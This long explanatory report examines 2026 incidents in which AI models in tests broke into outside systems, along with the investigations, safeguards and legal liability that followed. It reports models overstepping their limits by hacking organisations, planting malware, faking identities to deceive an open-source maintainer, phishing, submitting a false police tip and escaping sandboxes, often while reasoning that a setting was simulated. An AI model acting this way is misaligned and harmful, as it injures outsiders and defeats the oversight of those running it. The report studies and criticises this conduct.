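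The attack was much larger than any of the Claude incidents. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research prototype over roughly four and a half days. The longer Claude runs had about 2,000 actions each, though the companies may count actions differently. The attack's size probably made it easier to notice. OpenAI's technical report dates the incident to July, so Hugging Face must have gone public within about two weeks of the start.

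Hugging Face closed the two routes that the models had used to run code on its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This check mattered because developers download models from the platform, and a tampered one could have spread the damage to them. Only Hugging Face could check properly, because OpenAI's records would show what its models had tried to do but not the state of Hugging Face's systems afterwards.

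By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the attack. OpenAI contributed to it, but added only seven bullet points to its own earlier post and promised more after an internal review (Fortune, 2026). The victim therefore published a full account before the company responsible did. Because OpenAI contributed, the report is not fully independent of it, but each company could check the other's version against its own records. Nobody outside Anthropic has published anything similar about the systems that Claude entered.

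Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded generously to the incident. He credited OpenAI's cooperation and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". OpenAI had made a generous response easier by admitting responsibility within five days and helping with the investigation. Hugging Face also has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it relies on them to publish models on its platform. A company with no ties to the industry might have been angrier.

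### Safety filters and the investigation

Hugging Face's one serious complaint was about AI companies' safety filters. Its investigators wanted to use commercial AI services to analyse the attack, but the filters blocked the attack code and commands they needed to examine. They instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without using the developer's service. Running it on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the evidence inside the company, which matters when evidence may contain working passwords.

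Willison thinks the episode is the strongest case yet that unequal access to AI models is harming software security. OpenAI's technical report supports this view. It concludes that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, so the models attacking Hugging Face evidently faced fewer restrictions than the people investigating them.

The problem is hard to fix because an investigator and an attacker may paste the same commands into a chatbot. If AI companies relaxed the filters for everyone, they would help attackers too. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, which will help if Hugging Face is attacked again. But many organisations will learn they need this kind of access only during a break-in, and one without a security team is unlikely to have applied in advance.

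### The maintainer in the UK test

In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. A human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into the project's code, stopped it. According to Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity group, the model found the project by searching the internet, and the project's name happened to share a keyword with the fictional scenario. A similar coincidence had led Opus 4.7 to the company it attacked.

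The model opened an account on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and submitted a change that combined a working bug fix with a hidden program for installing malware. When the maintainer did not accept it, the model created a second account, posed as an independent developer and endorsed its own submission. SecurityBrief UK reports that after another rejection the model called the malicious code an accident, made superficial changes and submitted it again. It also began emailing people it had chosen as targets. Gooding adds in *UK Cyber Test* that the model planted instructions for other AI coding agents, apparently to get their help after people had not provided it.

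The attempt lasted 34 hours and failed. Mythos 5 had been far more successful with its PyPI package, probably because nobody has to approve a new package there, whereas a maintainer normally has to approve changes to an existing project. The maintainer could also refuse the code without knowing who had sent it or why. But this protection depends on the maintainer being alert. The bug fix was real and seemed to have a second developer's support, so a busier maintainer might have accepted the code.

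The AI Security Institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which means it did not notice the attack for at least the first 33 of those 34 hours. It then searched all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters off, took the other two. The institute published its findings on 4 August.

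According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute said it knew of no "real-world harm" but was treating the matter as a serious security incident. It must have meant "harm" narrowly, because the maintainer faced repeated attempts at deception and, as The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* points out, the model sent phishing emails to real people. No system is known to have run the malicious code.

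The institute was unsure how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage Willison quotes. The answer made little difference to the maintainer, because the code was malicious either way.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. This was not a hacking exercise, and Anthropic intended the model to use the real internet. Anthropic told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but did not forbid it to submit forms.

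Late on 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in its tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" around a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, which Anthropic acknowledged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields blank.

Nobody noticed for ten weeks. Novaknown gives the fullest timeline, much of which comes from the police:

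| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip, and the email alerting the police goes to spam |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs and stops the test |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 8 October | The police meet Anthropic and find the tip in their records |
| 9 October | The police and Anthropic both make the incident public |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, which could wrongly suggest that Anthropic knew about it all that time.

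Those nine days are harder to defend than the 72. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. But it understood the problem well enough to stop the test on the first day, and the web page showed whom to contact. In July, Anthropic had taken only three days to notify organisations that were probably much harder to identify. A false lead in a murder case was also a good reason to send a short warning first and the details later.

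When Anthropic contacted the police, it told them that it planned to publish a report that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police therefore had two days to check their records before the news came out, while the organisations in the July report had three days at most. Anthropic may have timed its notices to fit its publication dates, or it may have finished the notices and the reports at about the same time.

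The tip did little damage. The police said that nobody had reviewed it and that it never reached the centre that vets such information. They credited their own safeguards, but said it was no less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a murder. They added that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". They also said AI companies must "take all appropriate steps necessary" to restrict their models, a remark that TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* put in its headline.

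Anthropic says the model seems only to have been producing example content for its task. Novaknown objects that example content sent through a tip form looks the same as testimony, and that a spam filter in Philadelphia, rather than anything Anthropic had built, kept the impact small. Both objections are fair. Detectives might not have pursued a vague, anonymous tip very far anyway, but it could have wasted their time on a street where the model had seen nobody.

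### The rest of the October disclosure

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's 9 October report. In others, Claude exploited a flaw in a university's server, queried a state database that charges a fee by using access tokens it had extracted, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Claude agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form, according to press reports that Novaknown summarises. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

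One of the applications was submitted in May and the other 19 in August. By August, Anthropic was searching its records for harm to outsiders, but it had started with the hacking tests and left tests that seemed safer for later. Some of the mistakes in those later tests were ordinary. In a related exercise, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page.

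Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to, though the Philadelphia police identified themselves publicly. Those requests make it more plausible that the organisations in the four hacking incidents also wanted anonymity. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

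### Detection, delay and openness compared

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until the outside party knew | Outside party's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About two weeks at most | An announcement, then a 23-page report |
| Mythos 5 and the open-source project | The maintainer | Saw the malicious code on reviewing it | Refused the code |
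| Haiku 4.5 and the Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 81 days | A statement criticising the delay |
| The four Claude hacking incidents | Anthropic, as far as is known | From perhaps nine days to as much as eight months | None known |

The table cannot show how often victims notice an attack by an AI model. An incident becomes public only if the victim or the AI company finds it, so the table omits any that both missed. The cases do suggest that it helps to have people who can investigate an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, or whose job includes reading the code, as the maintainer's did. But the Philadelphia spam filter stopped the tip without anyone realising, and in the Claude hacking incidents, nobody had to approve what the models did.

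Even a victim that notices an attack may not be able to tell where it came from. Hugging Face had a good description of its attacker but did not know whose it was until OpenAI came forward. An organisation that finds a deleted account or a strange script has much less evidence.

In Philadelphia, as in the hacking incidents, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the harm. Reading test records promptly would have helped the outside parties more than sending notices faster, although a faster notice could have reached the police nine days sooner. Prompt reading would not have been enough in the UK test, where the model had 34 hours to try to influence the maintainer. Preventing that would have required a person or an automated monitor to watch the run live.

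Hugging Face and the police also had less reason to keep quiet than the organisations that Claude hacked. Hugging Face had users to reassure and had announced the break-in before it knew who was responsible. The police had no security failure to admit and could say that their safeguards had worked. The organisations that Claude hacked would have to explain their own weaknesses if they spoke publicly, so their silence is poor evidence that they were satisfied with how Anthropic treated them.

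The public criticism was not proportional to the damage. The police condemned Anthropic over a message that no officer had read, while Delangue praised OpenAI after its models had spent days attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's quick admission probably explains part of the difference. The company whose user data Opus 4.7 downloaded had stronger grounds for complaint than the police, but it has not complained publicly.

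## Testing error or model misconduct

In July Anthropic mainly blamed the way the tests were run, and in September it put much more weight on how the models had behaved. The two explanations are compatible, since a testing error gave the models a route to outside organisations' systems, and the models then attacked those systems without good reason to think they were allowed to. How much each contributed still matters to outside organisations, because a sealed network protects them from a faulty test but not from a badly behaved model that has internet access for legitimate work.

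### The July explanation

In its first report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An operational failure is a mistake in running the test, while in an alignment failure the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want.

Anthropic gave several reasons for this view. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, and a capture-the-flag exercise is by design an instruction to attack another system. Test builders often add realistic details, so a target that looked real might still have been part of the exercise. Anthropic also saw no evidence that any model pursued a goal of its own. However, it criticised how far Mythos 5 went and accepted that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of failure.

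This argument works best for a model that believed its targets were simulated. It doesn't fit Opus 4.7 well, because Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that this model had recognised the company as real and carried on. The absence of a private goal is not very reassuring either, because a model that only wants to finish its task should still check that it has the right target.

### What Anthropic changed its mind about

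The change had begun by 31 August, when Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and recklessness. It did not yet know whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that they were on the real internet.

On 9 September Anthropic went further and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. A week earlier, Casar had asked for evidence beyond the transcripts, arguing that it was needed because the case involved "a model that reasons its way past its own correct conclusion".

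Anthropic now calls the first problem biased reasoning, meaning that a model reads evidence selectively in a way that justifies what it is doing. It defines recklessness as continuing to try to solve a task even when this could cause harm. In experiments on the individual incidents, Anthropic found both problems in Mythos 5, mainly biased reasoning in the research model, and mainly recklessness in Opus 4.7.

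Anthropic does not consider this a new kind of misconduct. The models stuck to the exercises they were given, did not work with other AI agents and did not try to hide what they did. Anthropic had also seen milder examples before. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a system for users' credentials.

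These precedents make the models' behaviour less surprising and the testing error harder to excuse. Anthropic probably knew of some of them by the time of the later incidents, which gave it more reason to check that its hacking tests were sealed. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misconduct this severe, but they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

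### Would isolation have been enough?

Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is almost certainly right, because the models reached every affected organisation over the internet. But even with internet access, the models would have harmed nobody if they had stopped at the first system that might belong to someone outside the test.

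The UK AI Security Institute's test helps separate testing error from model misconduct. The institute's instructions also had gaps, but it had deliberately turned on internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain what Mythos 5 did to outsiders in that test.

Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment before attacking Hugging Face. Configuration mistakes were not confined to Irregular's environments. In August, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own recent internal tests and found that models had made use of various configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a break-in outside the test environment. The review found no model that had broken through a barrier to reach outside resources it was not supposed to access.

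The testing error also made the prompt false, which partly excuses Mythos 5 and the research model for doubting that the systems they found were real.

### Repeating the exercise in simulation

The real incidents involved only seven runs, too few to show how often a model would behave this way. Anthropic therefore built simulated versions with its auditing tool, which uses an automated auditor to invent the environment and respond to the model's actions. In the main scenario, the model is given a faulty capture-the-flag exercise to solve on a simulated internet. The only solution lies outside the stated scope, so a model that obeys the rules must fail. The prompts in the real incidents did not state a scope.

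Anthropic counted how many runs included at least one severely harmful action. These actions included breaking into an outsider's system, planting malicious code, faking an identity and deceiving a person. Across 150 runs, apparently for each model, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

A second scenario used ordinary technical work, such as software and data engineering, instead of hacking. The model could not finish the task without testing or breaking the limits of its closed environment.

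| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to get out of the closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

The 82% figure makes it unlikely that Mythos 5's behaviour on PyPI was a fluke. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had one of the lowest rates in the simulated hacking exercise but did the most serious known damage in the real ones. The real company's name nearly matched the fictional target's, which may have mattered more than any general willingness to attack outsiders. A low score in this simulation is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

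Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other released models in every simulation, but the company's own figures do not support this. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the closed environment more often than Mythos 5 did. In a third scenario, based on the Hugging Face attack, none of the released models attacked.

### Why the simulated rates are hard to interpret

The percentages do not predict how often a model would harm a real company. The auditor tries to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. Anthropic also does not know how often the same conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in ordinary use.

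A more basic difficulty is that a model is right when it calls the setting simulated. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it said the infrastructure was real but treated the people it dealt with as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they said the environment was simulated. The models may have had good reason to think this, because an AI model wrote the messages from supposed humans, and the messages may have sounded AI-written.

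Attacking an invented company harms nobody, so some of these runs may not show misconduct. However, Mythos 5 used the same justification on the real internet, where it was wrong. If a model treats "this is simulated" as permission to attack, its safety depends on how well it recognises simulations, and the PyPI incident showed how poorly a model can do this. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the setting was simulated, and were less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion.

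The UK test led to a similar dispute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. If they behaved better because they recognised the test, outsiders could not count on the improvement in ordinary use.

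### The training decision behind Mythos 5

Anthropic thinks one of its training decisions probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic had begun to include some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. The models needed to respond in a similar way in these incidents.

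Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, the first with early forms of a few of these tasks and the second without them. Training for the second version also penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic had doubts about the quality of the tasks and weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

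Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that removing the tasks was a mistake. It no longer thinks the tasks were a major cause of the laziness, and says it will not accept this sort of compromise when it trains more powerful models.

To measure the effect, Anthropic took a copy of the model from partway through training and continued training it on a wider set of alignment tasks. Anthropic then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in simulated scenarios designed to bring it out.

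| Model | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Copy from partway through training | About 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | About 4.1 |
| Same copy, trained further with more alignment tasks | About 2.8 |

This is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, but it does not show how the rejected version would have behaved. That version had only a few early tasks, and at the time Anthropic found that both versions misbehaved in similar ways at slightly different rates. Biased reasoning is also not the whole explanation, since Opus 4.7 scored a little worse than Mythos 5 on this measure but took far fewer severely harmful actions in the simulated hacking exercise.

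Anthropic found another possible influence in the practice tasks. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website or application was simulated. In one episode, it had no payment card, so it used a colleague's. The websites were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations inclines its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But this behaviour became rarer during training, so training does not seem to have encouraged it overall. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

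Flawed practice tasks can do more harm when a model learns to cheat on them. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. That model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, which no released Claude model did. In spring 2026, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its practice tasks for problems, including opportunities to cheat, and returned them to use only after fixing them. It admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about other tasks. It suspects, but has not proved, that the remaining flaws contributed to the July incidents.

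If Anthropic is right about its training, some of the models' misconduct also resulted from human error, because the people who trained Mythos 5 made a mistake before anyone connected the model to a faulty test.

### Changes to protect outsiders

On 31 August, Anthropic announced new safeguards meant to protect outsiders even when a model misbehaves. They do not depend on settling how much the models were to blame.

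The most important change for outside parties is stricter isolation. By default, a hacking test must now run in a closed environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to look for a way out, and to stop and report any it finds. This check should be done under close human supervision and without internet access. Anthropic has also moved its own high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation.

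If isolation fails, a live monitor should stop the run. Anthropic's monitor checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that the monitor reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Such a monitor could have halted a run when the model first reached the internet. Mythos 5 did so about 1,350 actions before it published its package.

Anthropic has asked all organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same practices. They must also tell the model which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains clear even if someone has left a connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false, and may lead the model to conclude that whatever it can reach is not the internet.

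In August Anthropic said it had asked partners to commit to these practices, and in September it called them requirements that partners "must meet". It has not said who checks that partners comply or what happens if they do not. The practices allow some tests with internet access, if Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its scope. They include no deadline for warning an outsider whose system a model has entered.

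Anthropic resumed outside hacking tests under these practices. In October, after the false murder tip and similar cases, it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

### Outside judgements

Reactions in July partly depended on the comparison with OpenAI. Willison (2026) called the new disclosure "something of a pattern" but found the incidents "less impressive". That is a fair judgement of technical skill, since the Claude models had not needed to break out of anything. It is less useful for assessing the harm, because an organisation with a weak password can lose its data to a basic attack.

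In the letter of 2 September, Casar criticised Anthropic's oversight, accusing the company of not treating the incidents "with the seriousness required" and asking whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the test networks' traffic logs. Casar also pointed out that OpenAI had quarantined its research model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and asked whether Anthropic would take comparable steps until METR had finished its review.

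By then, Anthropic had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and resumed most of them. In its September report, the company gave a detailed answer to Casar's request for experimental results but did not commit to holding back training or releases until METR had finished.

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate serious misconduct by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to look beyond the immediate fault and ask which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, which makes it harder to attribute the Claude break-ins solely to one badly configured connection.

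### METR's investigation

METR does not appear to have published any findings on the Claude incidents by early December 2026. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed, so the investigation may be continuing. In November, METR's home page featured a brief investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident but nothing similar about Claude.

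The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) reported in October that METR's researchers were also getting employee-level access to internal systems, and noted that this raised questions about their independence. Close access carries a risk to independence, but outsiders cannot check much if they see only what a company chooses to publish.

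Casar asked Anthropic to commit to releasing METR's findings in full. Anthropic did not say in its September report whether it would do so, or whether it could remove parts of the findings. In other work for Anthropic, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers.

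Anthropic had even more control over an earlier METR review of part of its August risk report. It could have vetoed publication, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR's reviewers expected different terms for future work.

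If METR can publish freely, it could check many of the claims for which Anthropic is now the only source. It could read the six transcripts that Anthropic has not released, test whether the models' stated beliefs match their behaviour, and study the Opus 4.6 run, which Anthropic has not examined in the same depth.

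## Legal duties and liability

A person who broke into these organisations as the Claude models did could face criminal charges. Whether Anthropic or Irregular committed a crime is much less clear, because computer crime laws depend on what people knew or intended, and nothing published so far shows that anyone at either company knew what the models were doing. A negligence claim seems more likely to succeed because it does not require intent. Liability also depends on where the affected organisations are, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

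### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Its offences include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, points out that Congress wrote the Act's rules on intent for human actors. No court has yet decided how to apply those rules when an AI system causes the break-in.

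Opus 4.7 carried out the acts that the offence describes, and apparently identified the company as real. But a model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the people who ran the test had the required intent, and they meant the model to attack an invented company on a closed network.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that this problem may be avoided by using a clause about recklessness, which here describes people's decisions, not a model's behaviour. The clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it switched off safeguards and ran a capable hacking model with some connection to outside networks.

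However, the clause relaxes the standard only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The argument also fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because OpenAI knew that its test environment had a link to outside software, while Anthropic thought its tests were isolated. If a prosecutor proved intentional access, the clearest damage would be the deletion of a user account by Opus 4.7. The Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, which copying data may not cause.

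Cohen and colleagues think two earlier cases support liability for AI break-ins. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. But unlike Anthropic, both defendants had deliberately sent software to other people's machines.

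Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can also treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding out. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice prompted by the OpenAI case, suggests that the doctrine could matter when a company gives a capable agent vague instructions. Anthropic's prompts set no scope, and it reviewed only a sample of its transcripts, which looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance.

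The case against Anthropic would be much stronger if it had ignored a warning. Casar says OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May and that nobody escalated it. Casar also says Anthropic did not fully answer when asked whether anyone had warned it of such an incident.

A US prosecution seems unlikely for now. An executive order of 2 June directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", but it did not widen the offence. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested the bureau would focus on people who build models in order to commit crimes, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

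### The UK Computer Misuse Act

British law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a prosecutor must show that a person intended to gain access to a program or data and knew that the access was unauthorised. Section 3 also makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer, but only if the person knows that the act is unauthorised.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks in its commentary *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. Such an offence would fit the Claude incidents much better than the present law. The current Act can apply to a foreign company if the computer it attacks is in the UK, but nobody has said that any of the four organisations is British.

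### Data protection and the Opus 4.7 victim

In Europe and Britain, the company that Opus 4.7 attacked could have legal duties of its own. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart put the main duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

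If the company is in France, the email addresses and chat histories that the model took are personal data. Deleting a user's account can also count as a breach, because the rules cover lost data as well as stolen data. If the company first heard of the attack from Anthropic on 27 July, it had until 30 July, the day Anthropic published its report, to notify the French regulator. The months before anyone noticed the attack would not count towards this deadline. If the company was the organisation that Anthropic had not yet reached, its deadline was later.

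Three days is short for a small company, but it could send a brief notice first and add details as it learned them. It might also have to tell its users, depending largely on what was in their chats. A regulator could then ask whether the company had protected the data properly, and might penalise it for weak security even though someone else's AI model carried out the attack.

Anthropic might have duties too, because its transcripts probably contain copies of the data. The Record saw legal risks for both companies. It is less clear whether Anthropic counts as a controller of data it never meant to collect.

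If the company is in the United States, state laws would apply instead. Many of these cover only certain kinds of data, such as passwords and identity numbers, so they might not apply to the theft of email addresses and chats.

### Negligence and other civil claims

Most civil suits over AI break-ins would probably rest on negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A claimant would have to show that the AI company failed to take reasonable precautions against harm it could have foreseen. Both the hacked companies and customers whose data was exposed could sue.

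There is good evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Anthropic knew that it had turned off its misuse filters and that the tests were safe only if sealed. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system. It succeeded and then, without being asked, built a route to the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic also had the January transcript in its records for months before the later break-ins.

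In its defence, Anthropic could say that it hired a specialist firm to build the environments and believed they had no internet access. That might explain the mistake, but not why nobody tested the connection. A claimant would probably find it harder to recover damages than to prove carelessness. Courts in many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the three organisations in the July report were outside any contract. A court might also reduce the damages if the victim's own security was poor.

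Other routes have their own difficulties:

- **The CFAA.** Victims can sue under the Act, but they must still prove a violation, including intent, and usually losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The Act also rules out claims for negligently designed software.
- **Agency law.** This can make a company answerable for someone acting on its behalf. Experts raised it with Newman (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees Are a Messy New Legal Frontier*, but the agents in such cases have always been human.
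- **Contract.** Lowenstein Sandler considers a breach of a platform's terms perhaps the most immediate claim in cases like the UK test, where GitHub confirmed a violation. PyPI might make a similar complaint about the account that Mythos 5 opened, though its losses were probably small.

In a California court, Anthropic could not avoid liability by arguing that Claude acted on its own. Since 1 January 2026, state law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Anthropic could still argue that its conduct did not cause the loss or that others were also at fault.

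Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Victims would then not have to prove carelessness. This would particularly help the organisations in these incidents, because Anthropic and Irregular hold most of the evidence about how the tests were run.

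### Dividing the blame between Anthropic and Irregular

A court could hold more than one company responsible, and the companies could then sue each other over how to divide the liability. The public evidence suggests the following division.

| Failing | Who seems mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| Internet connection left open | Irregular, for building the environments; Anthropic, for not checking them |
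| Fictional target given a real domain name (Opus 4.7) | Irregular |
| No scope in the prompts | Anthropic |
| Exit command that did not work (Opus 4.6) | Anthropic |
| Models' readiness to attack doubtful targets | Anthropic |
| Failure to notice the break-ins | Both |

Irregular's share of the liability would probably be largest in the Opus 4.7 incident, where it supplied both the open connection and the real name. Anthropic's would be largest in the Opus 4.6 incident, because a working exit command might have prevented the harm.

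Anthropic attributed the open connection in July to a misunderstanding between the two companies, so a court would want to know what each had told the other. Their contract, which is not public, may set out which of them pays for a mistake like this, but it could not take away an outsider's right to sue either company.

In August, 22 members of Congress wrote to Anthropic to ask whether it had verified its partner's environment and whether it had helped to design or review Irregular's monitoring, according to the letter published by Casar's office. If Anthropic had approved a weak monitoring plan, it would have more difficulty shifting the blame to Irregular.

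### AI incident-reporting rules

The new laws on AI incidents mostly cover much greater harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the largest AI developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. KQED reports that the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Under the law, catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

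None of the four Claude incidents comes close to those thresholds. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's tests were similar.

The EU AI Act may reach further. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include:

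- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, so the theft of European users' chats could qualify even though nobody was hurt. But the Act generally exempts tests done before a model goes on the market, which would probably exclude at least the early Opus 4.6 and the research model. The Next Web reported that European officials were discussing the incidents with Anthropic and OpenAI by the summer.

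Under both laws, the report goes to a public authority. Neither requires the AI company to warn the organisation that its model attacked.

### Legal and official action so far

The members of Congress also called for hearings and a full investigation into Anthropic's "culpability", and asked whether the company had shared information with law enforcement. By 24 September, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the AI break-ins. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular answered The Record's questions in July about legal action or contact with the police.

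Several other actions can look as though they concern the Claude incidents but are about OpenAI.

| Action in 2026 | Aimed at | Concerns the Claude break-ins? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 22 members of Congress, 10 August | Anthropic | Yes, the three then known |
| Casar's follow-up letter, 2 September | Anthropic | Yes, the same three |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry, September | OpenAI | No |
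| Lawsuit by a legal nonprofit, 29 September | OpenAI | No |
| Lawsuit by California's attorney general, 16 November | OpenAI | No |

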